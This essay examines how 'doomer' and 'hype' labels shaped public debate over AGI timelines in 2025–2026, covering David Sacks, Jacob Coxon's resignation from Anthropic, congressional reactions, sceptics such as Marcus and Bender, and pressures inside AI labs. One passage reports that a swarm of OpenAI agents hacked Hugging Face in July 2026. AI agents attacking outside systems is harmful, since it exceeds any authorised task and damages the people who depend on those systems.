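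More than 60 countries signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025). The R Street Institute, a think tank, presented the speech as a break with earlier summits and recalled that *Wired* had called the 2023 summit in Britain a "doom-obsessed mess". The US government no longer supported people who wanted international rules on AI, regardless of when they expected AGI.

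### Sacks and the "doomer narratives"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). This time he was disputing a forecast of how fast AI would advance.

*David Sacks is correct* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprints Sacks's argument in full. Sacks used "doomer narratives" to mean the prediction of a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself so fast that it leaves every rival behind and soon becomes superintelligent. He answered that the leading models scored about the same on benchmarks and that companies kept overtaking one another, which shouldn't be possible if one of them had taken off. He also argued that models were specialising, with none becoming best at everything,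 and that people still had to set their objectives, prompt them heavily and check their output. He concluded that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself", though he added that the race was dynamic and the situation could change.

Sacks disagreed with the forecasts on the merits, but he also attached the label "doomer" to them. The evidence showed that no company had taken off by August 2025, which is less than he claimed. *AI 2027* placed the great acceleration in 2027, so a close race two years earlier didn't contradict it, although Sacks was right that nobody had the large lead the scenario gave its leading company. The label also conflated expecting a fast take-off with expecting a bad outcome, though a person can expect a fast take-off and think it will turn out well.

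Part of Sacks's argument, his description of AI as something people must prompt and check at every step, was much less accurate by December 2026. That month, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* described frontier models as solving complex, multistep problems independently and writing their own internal code.

In October 2025 Sacks turned his criticism to Anthropic. Jack Clark, a co-founder and the company's head of policy, had published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which he wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage.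 Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Sacks's charge was about motive and did not depend on when AGI would arrive. He could have made the same complaint if Clark had feared the AI of 2090 and his company had supported the same state laws. The motive he alleged was a real possibility, because large companies can afford compliance costs that might ruin a small rival. But a company can gain from a rule and also sincerely believe that the rule is necessary.

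Anthropic's leaders responded by stressing their common ground with the administration. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the White House in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, rebutted the charge and cited Vance in his own support, while the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. Clark and Amodei evidently thought that a reputation for opposing the administration could hurt them. The label had some effect on how they presented their politics, but neither is on record as softening a forecast because of it.

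### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November Sacks extended the accusation from one company to a network, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who had mapped hundreds of organisations that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. She traced more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Cotra's forecast, was by far the largest of these donors.

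As evidence that the donations had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. The poll can't isolate the effect of the donations, because the two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, which could also affect opinions of AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasise. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, described earlier, are consistent with his account.

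The funding map does support the more modest point that agreement among a hundred groups funded by one foundation counts for less than agreement among a hundred independent groups. Adelstein answered that the field was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks made it sound, and that rich people's belief in a risk was no reason to dismiss the risk. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential and also posed unprecedented risks.

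Sacks kept returning to the same theme. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported his warning that pessimism could lose America the AI race. By June, Fortune headlines called him the former AI czar, but in August he was still attacking Amodei, saying that he wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in the headline of *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

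### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, giving up his equity. On 8 September he wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that two researchers still at the company publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and Samuel Marks wrote that it could happen in the next few years.

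The people whom critics called alarmists in 2016 had mostly warned of harm without giving an early date. Coxon's warning implied a short timeline, because AI can't kill everyone by 2030 unless it becomes extremely powerful before then. It is therefore hard to tell whether people who mocked the warning were reacting to the predicted harm or to the timeline.

Some of the coverage got the dates wrong. Prospect reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. A column in The Irish Times gave a probability above 10% that everyone would be dead by the next football World Cup, which is in 2030. The columnist seems to have combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline. If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, a 10% chance over the decade would be about 4% by the World Cup. As with *AI 2027*, some readers saw a bolder forecast than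 the forecaster had made.

Coxon chose to give up his job and equity in order to speak. His post expressed a belief that insiders had already stated publicly. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had said the year before that there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". *Prospect* observed that the claims were old and thought it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had set off such a reaction.

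Solender found a clearer example of lost standing in Congress. The ranking Democrat on a committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who came to the lawmaker with such extreme predictions usually undermined "their credibility". This is a penalty for the forecast itself, applied by someone who might write legislation, though it may also be ordinary inference from a claim the lawmaker found hard to believe. The lawmaker was hardly in a position to weigh the argument, and people in that position tend to judge the speaker instead. The same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI because it "would be a waste" to have staff learn about the subject in depth. Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, thought the average member of Congress had probably had little idea of what was going on in AI.

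The same lawmaker would criticise Coxon only anonymously. Politicians ask for anonymity for many reasons, but in a party where dozens of members were calling for urgent action, doubt about an extinction forecast had apparently become something to say off the record. The lawmaker lost respect for Coxon over the forecast but still supported the committee Coxon wanted.

Others in Congress took the warning at face value. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill to require a human-activated "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. But the Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed no sign of urgency, and the House was due to meet for only four more days before the November election.

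### Rent-seeking, conspiracies and guardrails

Several Republican senators suspected the warnings were a business tactic. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, described them in Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) as apparent "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted government to protect them from new competitors. Rick Scott said that when he was governor of Florida, companies that asked him to regulate them really wanted less competition. Ted Budd wondered whether AI companies were "generating their own demand for future security products".

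Cruz's explanation fits the companies better than it fits Coxon, who no longer drew a salary from the industry and had given up his shares. It has no bearing on whether the forecast is right. Scott also argued that people with families shouldn't build something that is going to kill them. Executives who signed the 2023 extinction statement had faced a similar objection and pointed to their rivals. Scott's objection applies less to Coxon, because he stopped. Budd opposed slowing down because China wouldn't, but he didn't dismiss the danger altogether and wanted companies to concentrate their engineering on safety.

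President Trump was more hostile. The weekend after Coxon's post, Amodei called for the race to superintelligence to slow down. Trump responded on Truth Social on Monday 14 September. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) quotes him as writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Trump said Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", alleged a "sick conspiracy against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China, and told "Conspiracy Theorists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware.

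Trump argued that the warnings had no substance, but he also implied that AI was enormously important when he wrote, "Whoever wins AI — wins!" A forecast that AI will soon be powerful can support slowing down, for people who fear losing control of it, or speeding up, for people who fear losing to China. Trump directed his insults at those who favored slowing down.

His threats had little visible effect on Amodei's access to the White House. Later that month Amodei signed an accord with Trump, as did Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord was voluntary and relied mostly on measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Trump had encouraged the industry to engage in "self-policing". The accord gave Amodei a public commitment from his competitors and let Trump avoid a binding law.

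### The case that it is hype

The critics in the press had less power than Sacks or Trump, but they made better arguments. Many also disliked the AI companies and accused them of spreading both the promises and the warnings.

In the October 2025 essay for MIT Technology Review, Heaven identified three features that belief in AGI shares with conspiracy theories. The first is a scheme flexible enough to survive failed predictions. Nobody agrees on what AGI is, so nobody can prove that it isn't coming. When GPT-5 disappointed enthusiasts in summer 2025, they moved their dates later without considering that AGI might be unattainable. The second is a hidden truth that only insiders can see. Researchers who took AGI for granted talked as if they knew something he didn't, but none could tell him what it was. The third is hope of salvation, which he heard in executives' promises of abundance and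 human flourishing.

Heaven also argued that the belief does harm. OpenAI and Nvidia had just announced a partnership worth up to $100 billion, with at least 10 gigawatts of computing. Christopher Symons of the health-care company Lirio told him that spending on this scale was a "huge missed opportunity" to solve known problems. Tina Law, who studies technology policy at the University of California, Davis, worried that lobbyists were talking to policymakers about extinction instead of inequality. An unnamed executive said AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because otherwise the company couldn't recruit people from the trading firm Jane Street. Heaven admitted that the analogy was imperfect and said he wasn't dismissing the field's real achievements.

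His argument about failed predictions is weaker than it sounds, because honest forecasters also move their dates. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the ten years from 2026 to 2035, so her median is the end of 2030. If 2026 passes without AGI, her median moves to the middle of 2031, even though she has learned only that it hasn't arrived yet. It would be more suspicious if she moved the date back a full year every year and could name nothing that would make her abandon the forecast. The *AI 2027* forecasters graded their predictions and have moved their dates in both directions, which believers in a conspiracy rarely do. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who thinks AGI may be five years away, told Heaven that sceptics were the ones relying on faith.

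Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, objected to the method, telling *The Irish Times* that predictions are guesses and that what people want influences what they expect. In one study, nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200, while the 89 superforecasters in another put extinction by AI this century at 0.38%. She concluded that the numbers are "all over the place because we are clueless". Part of the gap arises because the forecasts cover different events and periods, much as AI researchers gave different dates when surveyed about tasks and about occupations. Véliz thought the superforecasters were probably closer to the truth, but that group, from the 2022 tournament, had badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, which is a reason to trust their caution about AI a little less.

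She also said that for some people a doom forecast "might be a marketing strategy, at least in part". Marx, a Canadian tech critic who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, wrote in the newsletter Zeteo that the danger sounded like the plot of a blockbuster and that the industry couldn't be trusted to describe where the technology was going. James O'Sullivan of University College Cork, whose essay is the subject of Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, said that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it.

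Motive is a fair reason to discount a claim that one can't check, but discounting a claim doesn't make its opposite more likely. Suspicion of motives also has to be applied evenly. Singal pointed out in *Will AI Kill You?* that Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, has more reason than anyone to oppose a panic, yet Cal Newport, a computer scientist and podcaster, had held him up in the *New York Times* as a calm alternative to the doomers.

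Newport made a better argument in his column than the one Singal mocked. He wrote that leading figures at AI companies talk in apocalyptic terms because they belong to the rationalist movement, which has always talked that way, not because they have seen secret evidence. Heaven reports that many engineers at the top companies grew up reading Eliezer Yudkowsky. If so, warnings from ten of these engineers are closer to one opinion repeated than to ten separate judgments. Singal, who donates to effective altruist causes, called a cruder version the "weirdo argument", in which people dismiss AI safety because some of its advocates live unconventionally. This version is stigma, since the objection is to the speaker and not to the argument.

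The oldest objection is that people have expected technology to end civilisation many times before. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* traces popular fears of this kind to the years after the First World War, and lists later ones about nuclear war, overpopulation and pollution. None has come true. This history is a good reason to be suspicious of fashionable predictions of apocalypse, but it is weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction.

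### Forecasts that feed the race

In his 2026 essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argued that people who wanted to slow AI down had sped it up by insisting that AGI was near. He said their forecasts helped to make companies that hadn't delivered AGI rich by giving them free publicity, and persuaded the White House that large language models were critical to the nation's survival. He thought this might partly explain why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reacted so aggressively when Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in the loop.

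The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Altman gave this claim some support in 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and had got many people at OpenAI interested in it. It is harder to know what would have happened without them, since paid chatbots also attract investors and governments had military reasons to want the technology.

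Marcus criticised the forecasts' consequences as well as their accuracy. Even an accurate forecast that AGI is three years away may start a race. The people close to Open Philanthropy who discussed short timelines only in confidence in 2018 had the same worry. Anyone persuaded by Marcus would have a reason to keep quiet about an early date she believed, which would distort public forecasts just as fear of ridicule does.

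Marcus also thought the forecasts were wrong on technical grounds. In a draft from the summer of 2025, he listed language models' failures at telling the time, counting letters and following the rules of chess, and said he saw no evidence of AI outcompeting people outside menial work such as autocomplete for coding. The last point was soon out of date. Singal wrote in the autumn of 2026 that a large and growing share of programmers no longer program but supervise AI agents that do it for them. Marcus still wanted more work on AI safety, and said that even 10 to 20 years left wasn't a lot.

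Marcus regretted not publishing the 2025 draft and wrote that he should have spoken up sooner. Here a sceptic stayed silent while others forecast early dates, but he didn't say that anyone had made him afraid to publish.

### The sceptics' box

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, made a complaint that resembles the old one from believers in AGI. *Prospect* quotes her as lamenting "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She says journalists too readily believe industry insiders, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and ignore critics or relegate them to the "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe of University College London added that regulators who build rules around "a future fantasy" lose sight of where the real power lies.

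A BBC interview supports her. On 9 September, Geoffrey Hinton told *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god," and, according to *Prospect*, didn't ask how Hubinger had arrived at the figure. Gary Marcus had made the same complaint about Hinton's *60 Minutes* interview three years earlier.

Still, *Prospect*, *The Irish Times* and the *New York Times* all published sceptics that month, and Zeteo printed Marx's essay as one of a pair, the day after one by Nate Soares, who runs MIRI. This kind of pairing is close to what Bender meant by a box, since it presents the industry's warning as the news and the criticism as a reaction to it. A handful of examples on either side can't show how common it is. That would require recording who gets quoted, in which paragraph, and with what description, across thousands of articles.

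People who once felt excluded agree that their position has changed. Katja Grace of AI Impacts told Heaven that she had thought superintelligence was something "you definitely shouldn't mention if you want to be taken seriously in public", and that chief executives now mention it freely. Ben Goertzel, who had worried in 2002 that "Real AI" was too controversial for a book title, said AGI was now the career your grandmother recommends over business, and he felt almost nostalgic for when it was a fringe subject.

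Sceptics could now lose credibility because of their own track record. In 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined because he thought live debates were confrontational, but he replied in an open letter. He argued that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be extended from animals to people to machines. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

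Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, whatever the philosophical difficulties. He cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on any benchmark. He compared Pinker's argument to a 2017 joke paper "proving" that machines can never be larger than people because some things are long and others are wide, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person. He also reviewed Pinker's earlier doubts, including a 2022 guess that larger models would keep making mistakes such as failing to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do that addition easily.

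This exchange is mostly about evidence, and Alexander's history of the predictions damages Pinker's case but doesn't answer all of it. People who agree that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6 can still disagree about how fast it could cure a disease or build a weapon, because experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. Alexander also called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable", and joked that he had proposed a debate only because duels are illegal. Pinker denied having made personal attacks. Alexander was objecting to how Pinker had argued, and presumably would not have said the same of a sceptic whose posts he thought fair.

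### "Superintelligence is arriving"

In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote, "Superintelligence is arriving", and said that what humanity did over the next year would have great consequences. Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun had once dismissed forecasts of near-term human-level AI at the company, formerly called Facebook. Wang, who is 29, joined Meta in 2025 from the data-labelling company Scale AI.

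Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Wang was implicitly responding to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with help from the company's AI, Claude. Nobody had verified the proof. Wang's post is better evidence that Meta's staff had changed than that anyone had changed their mind, since the earlier doubters were different people.

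Few of the reactions that Common Dreams collected accused Wang of overstating progress. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein did, writing that there was "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger was the people who controlled the technology. More complained that he hadn't gone far enough. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the thrust of the post but noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it. Fithian also wanted public debate to stop "taking its cues from the AI industry". Bender has a similar complaint, but Fithian took the danger seriously, while she thinks talk of it distracts people.

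The article also cites Hinton's warning that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. This is a deadline for legislation, not a forecast of AGI, but a reader who sees only the phrase could easily mistake it for a forecast. If the year passes without catastrophe, critics may well count it as a failed prediction.

### Penalties and gains

Anthropic suffered the most visible consequences of any company in these disputes. White House officials attacked it by name, and according to Marcus it lost a military agreement to OpenAI. But by his account the military dispute was about how the government could use Anthropic's AI, and Sacks's dispute was about state laws. Neither dispute was about when AGI would arrive, so a company with long timelines and the same policies would probably have been treated the same way.

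Sanders and Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It had not passed by December, when Sanders said he would reintroduce it in January. Republican control of Congress explains the bill's failure to pass better than labels like "doomer" or "hype" do. In a Senate speech on 2 December, reported in IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, Sanders said that dismissing concerns about AI as alarmist meant relying on the "decency" and "honesty" of billionaires. He conceded that the critics might be right that AI would develop safely, but said he would rather take precautions.

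The people who gave the warnings gained more than they lost in the autumn of 2026. Besides signing the accord, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next frontier model while it strengthened safety measures. Lawmakers of both parties were circulating proposals for federal safety standards, independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting. A new group called Irreplaceable started a seven-figure campaign to halt frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

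The forecasts don't explain all of this. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and reports of further attacks followed. Those incidents could alarm voters and lawmakers who didn't believe any predicted date for superintelligence. The election in which Democrats won control of Congress was also about many other issues.

These events also don't measure how much a label hurts the person who receives it. Researchers could measure its effect on credibility by showing people the same forecast, telling a random half that it came from a "doomer" and the other half that it came from an AI researcher, and comparing how much each group believed it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't answer this question because they varied the news that people read about AI.

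The labels don't appear to have changed the forecasts of the people they were aimed at. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, eleven months after Sacks accused his company of fear-mongering. By then Hinton put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 10–20%, and on national television he called a colleague's similar figure reasonable. But both men have money, fame and an audience. The labels might have mattered more to a congressional staffer or junior official who expected AGI by 2030 and had to decide whether to say so in a memo to someone like the senator who sees rent-seeking or the ranking member who stops listening to people with extreme predictions.

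## Pressure toward short timelines in AI labs and safety groups

In some communities, people found it awkward to predict that AGI was far off, even while most AI researchers still considered talk of AGI disreputable. In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam", arguing that social and economic pressures were making people expect AGI too soon.

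She began with the staff of an unnamed AI organisation, who claimed that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, that many of their reasons were secret, and that publishing them would help somebody build AGI even sooner. A colleague told her that this would make a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it.

She argued that anyone asking for a large sum of money has to claim the project is worth it, and that an AI project is worth more if AGI is possible soon. She gave the example of Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that his team would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union later gave the Human Brain Project €1.3 billion.

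Fear of a rival can have the same effect. In the 1980s Japan's Fifth Generation project alarmed American computer scientists, and the US Defense Department responded with a large programme of its own. As the Japanese project was ending in 1992, some American computer scientists told the *New York Times* privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to get more government money. This is good evidence because they were admitting a fault in their own field.

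Taylor also looked at how the field treated its critics. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" that the popular techniques couldn't produce general intelligence. He later recalled that MIT colleagues who worked on AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, remembered making a point of eating with him openly.

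Dreyfus's story is one of the clearest accounts of a social penalty in the history of AI forecasting, since Weizenbaum confirmed it, and the person penalised was the sceptic. It happened before the first AI winter, when optimism was normal. But Dreyfus had compared his colleagues' work to alchemy, so some of them were probably reacting to the insult. Herbert Simon also had a low opinion of the argument, as well as of Dreyfus. He said he resented seeing the name of RAND, the think tank that published the paper, attached to "that garbage".

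Taylor's recent example was weaker. In 2018 Gary Marcus pointed out on Twitter that Yoshua Bengio now seemed to share his doubts about deep learning. Yann LeCun replied that he and Bengio were trying to solve the problem rather than criticise people, and a DeepMind researcher told Marcus to write for conferences instead of the *New Yorker*. Taylor thought that if critics must always offer a better route to AGI, the public will hear only about routes to AGI. But LeCun had long timelines himself, so he can't have been punishing Marcus for predicting a late date. Zachary Lipton, whom she also quoted, replied that she had taken him slightly out of context and that he was considerably more sceptical about near-term AGI than Marcus.

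### The replies to Taylor

Scott Alexander objected in the comments that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked in nonprofits, and that many of the people Taylor criticised were AI professors. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but he didn't think many of her readers got their timelines from businesses. He also argued that showing that one side is biased doesn't make the other side right. Religious believers, for example, might be biased towards thinking AI will never happen, but that wouldn't mean AGI was any closer.

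Another commenter replied that nonprofits and universities have even more incentive than companies to call a technology dangerous, because they sell advice about dangers. This is a fair point about their warnings, but it applies less to their timelines, since people also pay for advice about things 40 years away.

Alexander's strongest point was that he could imagine an equally persuasive essay "proving" a bias towards long timelines, so Taylor's examples shouldn't change anyone's mind much. She replied that she couldn't have written one honestly. There was some evidence of such a bias, though. Legg had described AGI researchers who hid their interest for fear of being labelled cranks, and a commenter under Taylor's essay wrote that long timelines were the dominant view in AI, because researchers associated short ones with hype and feared losing their funding if the bubble burst. Alexander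 suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying, but nobody seems to have run that survey.

They also disagreed about the word "scam". Taylor meant that people reason towards convenient conclusions without noticing, not that most of them consciously lie. Alexander thought it misleading to use the same word for such reasoning and for fraud.

She wrote that a well-reputed person in AI safety had discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments in public, since getting people to think about them might bring AGI closer. She was sceptical of short timelines, but people who believe in them face the same pressure to keep quiet. If the people with the best arguments for short timelines withhold them, outsiders hear only the weaker ones and will expect AGI later than they would if they had heard everything. One commenter proposed that people with secret reasons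 could still publish their probabilities for each date, and say how much of their confidence came from reasons they wouldn't share.

Six years later, a participant returned to the discussion and admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects. The participant wrote that the boosters of 2019 had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives. Taylor also graded one of her own forecasts in *2025 in AI predictions*. In 2023 she had expected that language models in 2025 would still fail at something close to a particular word puzzle that people find easy. She marked the forecast false and wrote that she had underestimated the models' progress, especially from those trained to reason.

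### Inside the companies

OpenAI's staff voted every year on when AGI would arrive. Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, reported that they mostly saw the vote as a fun way to bond, and that their estimates differed widely, but half of them thought AGI was likely within 15 years, or by about 2035. Published researchers surveyed two years later expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a harder milestone, around 2060.

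OpenAI's vote suggests that employees had little need to hide a late forecast in 2020. If half the lab expected AGI within 15 years, the other half expected it later or weren't sure, so doubters had many colleagues who shared their view. Still, holding a yearly vote on when AGI will come makes its eventual arrival seem like a shared assumption.

The culture later became more fervent. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that Ilya Sutskever had led staff in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party the year before, and that employees had made the phrase into an emoji for their internal chat. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises a later article, based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, which reported that Sutskever told three board members shortly before the board dismissed Altman in 2023 that he didn't think Altman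 should have "the finger on the button for AGI". He was treating AGI as something the company would soon have to control. An employee who expected AGI in 2060 would have found it hard to join such conversations, though nobody seems to have reported losing a job or a promotion for expressing that view.

Anthropic went further and made a short timeline its official position, telling the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes Anthropic as, to the writer's knowledge, the only AI company with an official timeline, and explains why the writer thought that timeline was too short.

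The companies' finances also depend on the forecast. Brian Merchant, in a report for the AI Now Institute, wrote that OpenAI had no business model before it released ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Its leaders believed AGI would eventually bring in profits, and in the meantime they pointed investors to the pursuit of AGI.

Paying staff partly in shares affects who joins an AI company. Suppose a company offers two equally good engineers $300,000 a year in cash and another $300,000 in shares at today's price, while a bank offers them $650,000 in cash. An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 thinks the shares will triple, so she values the company's offer at $1.2 million. One who expects it in 2060 thinks the shares are worth half their price, so he values the same offer at $450,000 and goes to the bank. The company ends up with staff who expect AGI soon, even though nobody has pressed anyone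 to change a forecast. Legg's interviews at DeepMind and Altman's appeal to the 1% who wanted to build AGI had a similar effect.

Some strong views circulated inside these companies long before outsiders paid attention to them. After Jacob Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat that his warning was "what we've all been saying", and another wrote that he "took the group chat public", according to *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a *New York Times* report reprinted in The Straits Times. They were mainly agreeing about the danger, but Coxon had said that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, so agreeing with him also meant taking an early date seriously.

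### Karpathy's ten years

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He wrote on X afterwards that his timelines were 5 to 10 times more pessimistic than those heard at a San Francisco AI house party. He also said that, without that comparison, ten years should count as very bullish.

Andrej Karpathy suggested that AGI was about ten years away, which he said was 5 to 10 times longer than guests at AI parties expected. The LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* calculates that the guests would therefore expect AGI in one to two years. The post jokes that those parties must be crazy, since people in the writer's own circle, who also follow AI closely, expected it in four to ten years. Karpathy was probably exaggerating or thinking of the loudest guests.

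Ten years is still a short timeline. In 2009, a ten-year forecast would have been much shorter than Legg's. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had described the same change that spring in an essay on how short even "long" timelines had become. The essay was shared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*.

The reaction to the interview suggests that a doubter with Karpathy's reputation had little to fear. *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that the head of a company that tracks prediction markets wrote that if this interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would, and that a podcast host said the technology community was experiencing whiplash. Both were surprised, but neither accused him of poor judgment. The LessWrong writer found it odd that the mood changed so much when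 nothing had happened and Karpathy's opinion was close to what many people already thought.

Karpathy soon changed his mind about part of it. In October he had said of AI agents that "they just don't work". By December he was leaving about 80% of his programming to them, up from 20% in November, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). He thought they had crossed some kind of threshold that month. But Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, pointed out that Karpathy used "agent" to mean something like an employee or intern one could hire. A tool that writes most of a program but needs an expert to watch it "like a hawk", as Karpathy advised, does not yet meet that standard.

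### Dissent among effective altruists

Effective altruists have paid for much of the work on AI safety, and by 2025 many of them expected human-level AI by about 2030. That December a member who disagreed posted *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* on the movement's forum. The writer admitted to feeling crazy and asked readers to keep the post until the AI bubble burst, because "nobody will listen to me now". The writer thought many members had no view of their own and trusted that the community was probably right. In the writer's view, Karpathy's interview had made such an impression because members weren't used to hearing forecasts even modestly more conservative than AGI by 2030, give or take two years.

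The writer described isolation and other people's deference, but didn't mention losing a grant, a job or a friend. People who disagreed replied at length. One thought the writer was more confident than the evidence warranted, and argued that even a 10% chance of transformative AI within the decade would justify the movement's spending on it. The same person wanted to bring back the habit of emphasising uncertainty, which was more common before ChatGPT.

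Other dissenters got similar treatment. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, posted in spring 2025, drew more than 50 comments, and one reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. A cognitive scientist who had been writing sceptical posts since 2018 criticised a paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. One of the two thanked him, accepted several of his points, and said short timelines looked less likely than they had six months or a year earlier.

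Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published *The case for AGI by 2030* in March 2025. A forum reader argued that the incentives on AI company chief executives made their forecasts weak evidence, and added that in 2023 Dario Amodei had predicted something that sounded a lot like AGI within two or three years. Amodei had actually said that in that time, a person who talked to a model for an hour might find it like a generally well-educated human. That is a much easier test, and the models of 2025 arguably passed it.

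In the most specific complaint about funding in the AI safety community, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky accused its main funder of favouring timelines that were too long. No one seems to have complained of a bias toward short timelines and named a specific grant or job. But young people with long timelines might never apply for work in AI safety, so they would have no rejection to report.

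### Four explanations

AI lab staff and safety researchers may share short timelines because they see evidence that others don't, because they already believed in AGI when they joined, because they defer to a few respected forecasters, or because they profit from the belief. Each explanation can be tested.

| Explanation | What one should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Insiders see evidence earlier | Outsiders' forecasts later move towards the insiders' dates, and insiders move theirs both ways as results come in |
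| Believers select themselves | Staff had short timelines before they joined, and keep them after they leave |
| People defer to a few forecasters | Members' dates bunch together, and move when the respected forecasters move |
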